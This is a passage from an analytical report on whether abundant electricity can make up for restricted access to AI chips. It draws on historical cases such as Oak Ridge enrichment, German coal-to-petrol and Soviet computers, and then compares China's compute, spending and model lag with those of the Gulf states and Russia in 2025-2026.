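Some states have made up for an inefficient method by using more electricity, coal or labour, much as Huawei uses more chips to match the performance of Nvidia's systems. The American effort to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs took this further than any other case here. Wartime Germany, by contrast, could not use its surplus tanks in place of fuel.

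### Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave alike in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by weight, and uranium-235 is only 1.3% lighter. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, relied mainly on two separation methods, both used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

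The Y-12 plant used magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Its machines, called calutrons, sent a stream of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. After a half-circle 2 metres across, the two isotopes would land about 13 millimetres apart, so the machine could collect them separately. Y-12 had 1,152 calutrons, according to the Nuclear Museum. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks* describes the larger tracks of calutrons as 122 feet (37 metres) long, with 96 tanks in each.

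The magnets needed huge copper coils, but copper was scarce because the armed forces needed it too. The project instead borrowed silver, which conducts electricity slightly better, from the Treasury. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* reports that contractors melted down more than 14,000 tons of bullion between October 1942 and September 1944 and cast it into coils and heavy conductors. The Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* values the loan at $600 million and says that all but 67 tons were returned after the war.

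Oak Ridge's other main method, gaseous diffusion, pushes a uranium gas through membranes with microscopic openings. Molecules containing uranium-235 move slightly faster, so they get through a little more often. One pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Even with perfect membranes, getting from natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 takes about 1,670 passes. Compressors have to repressurise the gas before each pass, which uses a great deal of electricity.

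A centrifuge separates the isotopes far more efficiently by spinning the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but could not make them run reliably, so it gave up on them and relied on large amounts of electricity instead. By 1945 Oak Ridge was drawing roughly 300 megawatts, about 1% of American electricity and twice as much as the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example.

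### The price of the cruder method

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of uranium and how far a plant enriches it. The Italian research agency ENEA (2007) puts electricity use at 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 50 to 60 for centrifuges. La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* gives figures of 2,500 and 50.

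These sources may have copied the figures from one another, but the diffusion figure can be checked against Georges Besse, a French diffusion plant. According to La Radioactivité, the plant could supply 90 reactors of 1 gigawatt each. Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment* says such a reactor needs 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, so the plant's capacity was about 9 to 11 million SWU a year. At 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would have drawn about 2.6 to 3.1 gigawatts. This is consistent with La Radioactivité's statement that the plant used the output of three or four neighbouring reactors of about 0.9 gigawatts each. The centrifuge figure is harder to check, but even if centrifuges needed 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU, diffusion would use about 40 times as much electricity.

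| Product | SWU | Diffusion (kWh) | Centrifuge (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram of reactor fuel (3.6% uranium-235) | 4.5 | 11,000 | 225 |
| A year's fuel for a 1-gigawatt reactor | 110,000 | 275 million | 5.5 million |
| 60 kilograms of bomb material (90%) | 11,600 | 29 million | 0.6 million |

The last row shows why the penalty was bearable. With a mature diffusion plant, enriching the uranium for one bomb takes about as much electricity as 2,900 American homes use in a year. Oak Ridge used far more because its plants were new and the calutrons were even less efficient. But the programme needed only a small, fixed quantity of uranium, and the government would pay almost anything for it. Uranium-235 from a calutron is also just as good, gram for gram, as uranium-235 from a centrifuge.

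A fixed goal also let the builders stop improving the design. According to Y-12's own history, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on freezing the original design while scientists in California were still finding improvements. A frozen design would be a serious handicap in a contest where the rival's machines get better every year.

Electricity alone was not enough. Diffusion needed membranes that could survive a corrosive gas, and Y-12 was always short of workers who could meet its specifications, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But La Radioactivité says diffusion needed so much electricity that medium-sized countries could not enrich uranium while it was the only technique.

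Once enrichment became an ordinary business, the cheaper method replaced the more expensive one. Georges Besse ran until 2012, partly because its owners had paid for it long before. The centrifuge plant that replaced it has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and would draw only about 43 megawatts at 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

### German petrol from coal

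Germany had little oil but a great deal of coal. Krammer (1978) describes in *Fueling the Third Reich* how the chemist Friedrich Bergius had found a way to turn coal into oil by 1921. His process, hydrogenation, forces hydrogen into coal at 400 to 600 °C and 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure. A rival method, Fischer-Tropsch, breaks coal down into gas and makes liquid fuel from the gas. Stranges explains in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* that hydrogenation grew much faster because it was the only one of the two that produced high-quality petrol, including aviation fuel.

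Imported fuel was several times cheaper, so the industry depended on protection from imports. The duty on imported oil rose from 77 to 129 Reichsmarks a ton in 1930, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*, and Krammer puts the duty on imported petrol at 271 Reichsmarks by the end of 1936. That year Hermann Göring promised to make Germany fully independent in fuel within 18 months. Under the plan, ten new hydrogenation plants would be built for 1.15 billion Reichsmarks, and domestic fuel output would triple to 4.3 million tons by 1940.

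Steel, labour and private capital all ran short. Planners cut the target by 15% in 1938, and output in 1940 was still about 5% below the new target. This output was roughly four-fifths of what Göring had promised, a respectable result for an industry that had barely existed a decade earlier.

The synthetic fuel industry was nevertheless too small for the war Germany chose to fight. It made about 21 million tons of fuel between 1939 and 1945, less than two months of American oil production at the 1939 rate. Sources disagree about how much Germany relied on it. *German Developments in the Production of Synthetic Liquid Fuels* puts synthetic fuel at 29% of the oil available to Germany at the peak, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *Early Days of Coal Research* gives half. The lower figure includes Romanian and Hungarian oil in the total and leaves out some products of coal. Germany had almost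 no alternative for aviation petrol, of which more than 92% was synthetic according to the Department of Energy.

Demand also grew with each campaign. Krammer estimates that the army used about 100,000 tons of fuel a month in 1940 but 268,000 tons of petrol in June 1941, when it invaded the Soviet Union. Krammer thinks the supply from Germany and its allies could have met Germany's needs if Germany had stopped conquering new territory. To free fuel for the army, the government cut civilian petrol use from about 200,000 tons a month to less than 24,000. By 1944 some 86,000 vehicles in Germany ran on gas from onboard burners, most of which burned wood or peat. The army had also fitted burners to at least 50 Tiger tanks.

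These few large plants also made much of Germany's nitrogen, so bombing them cut supplies of both nitrogen and fuel. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000 during 1944, and that factories began filling out the explosive in shells with rock salt.

Krammer puts the permanent loss of fuel-making capacity at only 13% and blames the collapse of transport for most of the shortage at the front. This can be reconciled with the survey's figures, because a plant that workers keep repairing loses little capacity permanently, even if bombers return before it can produce much.

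The Allies banned synthetic fuel production after the war. By the time West Germany fully lifted the ban on coal hydrogenation in 1951, three of the plants had switched to refining crude oil. Chinese chipmaking is similarly vulnerable because SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors and still depends on foreign machines. The United States can put pressure on it through export rules instead of bombing.

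### What the Soviet Union could copy

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. Computers became one of its main concerns. The Soviet Union had ample energy, very large heavy industries and excellent mathematicians, and it started well. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, dates its first stored-program computer to 1951, only two years after Britain's. Goodman's dates for later machines show how the gap widened:

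| Step | West | Soviet Union | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a stored program | 1949 | 1951 | 2 |
| Large computer with transistors | 1958 | 1964 | 6 |
| Successful use of integrated circuits in medium-sized computers | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7 to 8 |
| IBM's System/360 family and its Soviet-bloc equivalent, Ryad | 1964–65 | 1972–73 | about 8 |
| IBM's System/370 family and Ryad-2 | 1970 | 1979–82 (expected) | 9 to 12 |

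Although the machines are not perfectly matched, and a country that copies proven designs has to wait until they are proven, the trend is clear. The Soviet bloc took as long to develop Ryad as IBM had taken to develop the original, and IBM was working on its next family of computers in the meantime.

The design on paper was the easiest thing to copy. Ryad machines used the same instructions as IBM's, so they could run software that had taken IBM and its customers tens of thousands of person-years to write. Goodman saw no effective way to keep that software from the Soviet bloc, because thousands of IBM customers around the world already had it.

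Hardware was much harder. Soviet engineers reproduced the functions of IBM's machines but not their parts or manufacturing methods. Memory was slow and scarce, and disk drives and printers were the weakest part of the system. Soviet factories also built far fewer computers. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970, while Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 machines of the Ural-10 family, which came out at the same time.

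Ryad improved matters once the leadership gave it priority. The project drew on 70 to 80 research and production organisations and several hundred thousand people, and by 1979 Soviet output of computers was second only to that of American companies. By then the country was making more machines than it could maintain. Factories earned bonuses for the number of processors they produced, so they had little reason to install or repair them. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad for three hours a day instead of fifteen because the machine overheated without air conditioning.

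Goodman does not list a shortage of electricity among the obstacles. More power stations would not have improved computer memory or made factory managers care about customers. Soviet engineers also could not easily make up for slow computers by joining thousands of them together, as Huawei does, because the techniques for splitting one job among that many machines came later.

CoCom's export controls probably worsened a lag in computing that the Soviet Union had brought on itself. Goodman's evidence indicates that the Soviet military could have had better computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them, and that Moscow's own travel restrictions kept its engineers from learning from Western colleagues. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports, concluding that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Cappiello (2010), in *Minding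 the Gap*, argues that changes in the controls led to changes in Soviet policy, so the controls mattered, but it is hard to say how many years of the lag they account for.

This makes the Soviet case less discouraging for China than it first appears. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are demanding customers with strong software engineers, and they compete with each other. But China still shares the Soviet disadvantage of following a leader that keeps improving. If the leader's chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, a follower two years behind uses about twice as much power for the same work. A follower four years behind, which is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's lag, uses 3.8 times as much, and one eight years behind uses almost 15 times as much.

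### Old chips and cheap power in Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners routinely deal with outdated chips. Their machines make trillions of guesses a second at a number that passes a mathematical test, and the owner of a machine that finds one receives newly issued bitcoins and transaction fees. Each guess is independent, so the chips need neither fast links nor large memories, and a thousand old chips do a thousand times the work of one.

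For a miner who already owns the machine, it is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs:

break-even electricity price = income per trillion guesses ÷ electricity per trillion guesses

Suppose mining pays 5 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second. The table applies the formula to three machines from Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, using its approximate ratings and ignoring cooling and staff costs.

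| Machine | Year | Joules per trillion guesses | Break-even price (cents per kWh) | Break-even price if income halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 98 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Antminer S19 Pro | 2020 | 29.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Antminer S21 | 2023 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 6.0 |

The 2020 machine loses money when it runs on electricity at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average for American data-centre locations, but makes a profit at 5 cents. The 2016 machine uses 5.6 times as much electricity as the newest one and is profitable only where power is almost free. In general, a chip that uses twice the electricity for the same work breaks even at half the electricity price.

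Cheap power also gives miners less reason to upgrade. Replacing the 2020 machine with the 2023 one saves 12 watts for each trillion guesses per second, or about 105 kilowatt-hours a year. If the new machine costs $15 per trillion guesses per second, it pays for itself in 2.9 years when power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and in 7.1 years when it costs 2 cents. Miners with very cheap power therefore have good reason to run machines that others have discarded.

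The advantage does not last, because the Bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of the test about every two weeks to keep issuing new coins at a set pace, however many machines take part. When competitors install better chips, each guess earns less, and the electricity price at which an old machine breaks even falls. Paying half as much for power keeps a machine profitable only until income per guess has halved again, which takes about two extra years if income falls by 30% a year.

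AI chips are much less sensitive to the price of power than Bitcoin chips. Electricity is only about 5% of what their tokens sell for, by the energy executive's estimate cited earlier. An operator who already owned the chips could use many times as much electricity per token before the power bill alone made them unprofitable to run. Cheap electricity can therefore determine which Bitcoin chips run, but a company short of AI chips will usually run whatever it has, even at ordinary power prices. Anyone can also buy old mining machines, while export controls cover older AI chips such as the A100 as well as newer ones.

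### Fixed and moving goals

| Case | What was missing | Cost of the substitute | Did the goal move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | An efficient method | 40 to 50 times the electricity | No |
| German fuel | Oil | Several times the price of imports | Yes, as the war spread |
| Soviet computing | Good components, memory and service | A lag that grew from 2 years to 8 or more | Yes |
| Bitcoin mining | Efficient chips | Up to 5.6 times the electricity | Yes, as rivals upgraded |

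Extra electricity made up for inefficient machines when the machines themselves were available. Oak Ridge could build as many calutrons as it needed, and miners could buy old machines, so both needed only more power to run them. The Soviet Union lacked good equipment, which its energy could not replace.

China's chip industry has both problems, but in very different proportions. Huawei's systems need two to four times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same work, a far smaller handicap than Oak Ridge's. If Nvidia's efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a Chinese chipmaker would have to fall almost 12 years behind before it needed 50 times as much electricity. But Huawei cannot scale up chip production the way Oak Ridge scaled up its calutrons, because it lacks the memory and the best machines for printing processors. Oak Ridge could use Treasury silver in place of copper, but Huawei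 has no such substitute for what it lacks.

How much this matters depends on whether China has a fixed goal. If Huawei's site at Horinger spent 200 days matching the largest training run known in 2025, the model would be no worse for having been trained on inefficient chips. But if the goal is to match the leader, the largest training run would more than double in size during those 200 days at recent growth rates.

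## How energy-rich states with limited access to chips have fared

By late 2026 the United States had restricted China's access to AI chips for four years, and China had spare electricity throughout. That is long enough to assess how much compute China has gathered, how good its models are, and how much abundant electricity contributed to each. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia also have plenty of energy and limited access to American chips, and their results have been very different.

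### Counting chips and counting compute

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, about three to one. The projection uses shipment data from SemiAnalysis. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what China can use.

It also treats all chips as equal, which favors China far more. CSIS notes that the gap in compute is larger than the gap in chip numbers because American chips are better. Its breakdown of the Chinese total and the peak speeds given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much larger.

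| Chips in China | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.32 to 1.0 | 0.25 to 0.79 million |
| Nvidia H20 and similar | 1.9 million | 0.15 | 0.29 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 0.38 to 0.76 | 0.72 to 1.44 million |
| All | 4.6 million | 0.27 to 0.55 | 1.3 to 2.5 million |

The ranges are wide because CSIS does not separate the A800 from the much faster H800, or the 910B from the 910C. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a world total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which implies about 11 million H100-equivalents in the United States. The American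 lead over China is therefore three to one in chips but between four and nine to one in compute.

Other estimates of China's total compute fall in or slightly above the same range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated how much compute Chinese companies' workloads needed and got 2.8 million. As ChinaTalk admits, the second method involves much more guesswork, and both numbers could be wrong and agree only by coincidence.

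Smuggling is the largest unknown in China's chip supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which puts that total near 2 million. If the high figure is right, China has almost a million more than that.

China's share of the world's AI compute is lower when measured by ownership than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The five largest of those American companies owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at least 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all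 of China.

One comparison in the CSIS paper seems to overstate the American lead in computing power. It finds a ratio of 30 to 1 between the H100s of five American laboratories at the end of 2024 and a Chinese target of 300 EFLOP/s for a national computing network. But it counts each H100 at about four times its 16-bit speed. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit numbers, the ratio is about 7 to 1. The target was also a poor guide to what China could build, since the country's official total had passed 2,000 EFLOP/s by June 2026. CSIS suspected that the low target might be meant to mislead.

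The gap has probably widened since. Adding the earlier estimates of new chips in 2026 gives about 28 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3 to 4 million for China, or seven to nine times as many for the United States. These totals exclude the H200s stored in Hong Kong and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

At the end of 2025, China could have powered many times as many AI chips as it held. Its 2 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents would need 5 to 7 gigawatts, assuming each used roughly 2,100 watts, as at Huawei's Horinger site, plus cooling. That is at most 0.6% of China's average electricity output. By comparison, American AI data centres had about 15 gigawatts.

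### Spending on data centres

American companies also spend far more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

For China as a whole, the DC Journal opinion article *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 65% in 2025, with $70 billion of investment. Beijing's draft plan for a $295 billion national network would add $59 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. That annual amount is less than a tenth of what the four American companies planned for 2026.

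The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls also make compute about 60% more expensive in China. It estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If American companies paid the price without the 60% increase, they got more than six times as much compute as Chinese companies did.

The controls partly explain the low spending, since companies cannot buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Brookings also lists limited capital as a constraint, especially for start-ups. Cheap electricity does little to solve either problem because power is only about 7% of a data centre's yearly cost.

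### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and a country's lag is the time it takes to match a score the leader has already reached. By this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

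Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026 vary with the model and the test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes April tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but comparing open models with closed ones doesn't directly measure China's lag behind the US.

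Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests by the British and American governments, found the model "significantly below" the most recent leading models on cyber tasks. The headline about an erased lead therefore went too far, because a model can catch up in one skill and remain far behind in another.

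The autumn results are similarly mixed. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth of 215 comparable models on the firm's Intelligence Index. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index. By 4 December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), although on another index it had matched an American model within 93 days. These results are consistent because the American model it matched was no longer the best.

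Three to eight months is a fair range for how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as Washington and American laboratories tighten access.

Some analysts express the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford's annual AI survey. Two models that score 97 and 94 out of 100 on a test are 3% apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also warns that AI is advancing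 faster than the tests built to measure it.

### Why a small lag does not show that power filled the gap

Electricity has not made up for missing chips in China, where laboratories have not used larger numbers of weak chips to match American training runs. The best-known Chinese models of 2025 came close to American models in performance, but Epoch AI estimates that their training runs were far smaller.

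| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

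Epoch AI calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in compute. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about two points below Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

At the efficiency of the H100 cluster in the earlier example, Kimi's training run would have needed about 4.5 gigawatt-hours, which China generates in 13 seconds. Huawei's systems would have used perhaps three times as much, or 40 seconds of China's generation. Experiments, failed runs and later refinement add to the total, but Moonshot could have trained this model in a country with a small fraction of China's electricity.

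More efficient training explains part of the result. Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-R1, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the compute per token to about a tenth of what a dense model of the same size would need. Followers also benefit from algorithms that improve while they catch up. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, a laboratory seven months behind needs about half as much as the leader did. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach than American ones, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance.

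These savings do not explain everything in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about as much compute as Qwen3-235B but scored almost six points lower. Alibaba may have trained its model better. It may also have had better training data, some of which could have come from American models.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can supply such data. The American developer has already used chips and electricity to find good answers, so a Chinese laboratory that distils its model benefits from American compute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way, and that American firms also help to supply training data. The committee's chairmen favour a harder line on China, so their judgement needs independent support.

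Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some evidence of distillation in Kimi K3's uneven skills. American laboratories restrict help with serious cyberattacks, so a model that learned from their models' answers might well be weaker at cyber tasks than at ordinary programming. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, though Moonshot could also have put less effort into cyber skills.

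China also gets computing power from foreign chips, which is not a case of electricity making up for a lack of chips. More than half of the 4.6 million chips in the CSIS count are versions that Nvidia made for China. Smugglers brought in others, and Moonshot expects its major releases to take at least twice as long if it loses the computing it rents abroad.

The lag is also measured only between the best models each side has released, where a compute lead shows least. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that compute determines how many AI "employees" an economy can put to work. A country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies, even if each is no more capable than its rival's. The AI Futures Project's partial explanation for why five times the compute yields a lead of only three to six months is that both countries divide their chips among many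 companies and among uses other than AI.

CSIS draws a different lesson from this division, arguing that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and might later match clusters of 500,000 or more. It expects this approach to fail once a single leading model requires millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. If so, a small lag in 2026 is weak evidence about the lag in 2030.

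### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something that outsiders could in principle check.

| Main cause | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| Extra power | The best models come from very large clusters of domestic chips with high electricity use |
| Efficient methods | Training runs are small, and other laboratories get similar results from the published method without using AI-written data |
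| Distillation | American companies' records show huge volumes of suspicious queries, and the models are weak where American models refuse to answer |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Companies that lose access slow down, while those on domestic chips do not |

The evidence on the first row is thin so far. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview show that domestic chips can train serious models, but Moonshot and DeepSeek built China's AI reputation mainly with help from Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI used satellite images and power connections at Horinger, and the same methods could reveal whether much larger domestic clusters exist.

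The next year should provide a rough experiment, because the American rule on rented chips takes full effect in February 2027. But American laboratories are also clamping down on distillation, so if China's lag grows, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it. Comparing companies would help. If Moonshot slows while Meituan keeps its pace, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause. If both slow, the limits on distillation are the more likely cause, unless Huawei's supply also falters. If neither slows, efficient methods or domestic chips must have mattered more than American officials think. A strong case that electricity made the difference would also require training compute to rise in step with new domestic clusters.

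### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap gas, strong sunshine and very large state investment funds. Since October 2023, American companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to either country, largely because the US government feared that the chips would reach China.

The United Arab Emirates had already shown that a country can develop a large model without relying on domestic energy. Developers there trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s in Amazon's cloud, so they rented both the chips and the power.

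Emirati companies made political concessions to get chips of their own. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese firms and began removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, on security terms the two companies worked out with the US and Emirati governments.

Much larger promises followed when President Trump visited the region in May 2025. G42 was to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the users of its first gigawatt. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the Emirates promised to tighten their protections against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. Humain, a new state-backed Saudi company,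 announced that Nvidia would supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of the two companies, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of its annual share under the reported agreement. Deliveries had been smaller still. Microsoft said that month that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100s) in the Emirates under earlier licences, and had new licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s.

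Energy helped the Gulf states win these deals because American companies struggled to get quick grid connections at home. But energy was hardly enough by itself, since the Gulf states also offered money and a break with Huawei. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) urged Washington to keep building data centres with both countries, but with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. On those terms, a Gulf state can have a great deal of compute, but only as much as Washington licenses.

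### Russia

Russia generates about 1.2 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, more than any country except China, the United States and India. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia stopped selling there.

The largest Russian AI systems with published details date from before the invasion. In 2021 the internet company Yandex put three supercomputers into service with a total of 3,776 A100s, equal to about 1,200 H100s. Some newer chips have arrived through intermediaries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August, worth about $300 million. If each held eight H100s, these servers supplied seven times as much compute as Yandex's three machines. On that assumption, the two sources total about 10,000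 H100-equivalents, which is a minimum for the country because other imports must exist. China has at least 200 times that amount.

German Gref, who runs the state-controlled Sberbank, has called graphics processors the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. President Putin has told the government and the bank to work with China on AI, but Huawei cannot meet demand in China.

Russian companies produce usable models, including Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. They save compute partly by building on foreign work. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba had already done much of the computation. Neither company has come close to the leaders. In a tally by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used for frontier models.

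### What the energy bought

The Gulf licences, Huawei's site at Horinger and Russia's known imports make a rough comparison possible. The power figures leave out cooling.

| | Horinger, China | One Gulf licence of 2025 | Russia, known systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 88,000 | about 10,000 |
| Power for computing (megawatts) | 170 | about 70 | about 14 |
| Source of the chips | Huawei | Nvidia, with American approval | Nvidia, from before the sanctions or through intermediaries |

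With Nvidia's GB200s, Horinger would need only about 65 megawatts instead of 170. China therefore used about 105 megawatts of extra electricity to make up for less efficient chips, a real but small substitution. This worked because Huawei had chips to install. Russia could supply 170 megawatts as easily as China can, but it has no comparable chipmaker.

The Gulf states used their energy to bargain for chips. Each licence gave them slightly more compute than Huawei has at Horinger, and that compute uses less than half the power. In return, they had to accept American conditions. Russia's energy gives it little bargaining power with Washington while the sanctions last.

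China has also bargained for chips, but with rare-earth magnets. When the US government again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over magnets. American carmakers had already stopped production lines for lack of Chinese magnets, whereas American companies can do without Chinese electricity because they can build data centres in Texas or Abu Dhabi.
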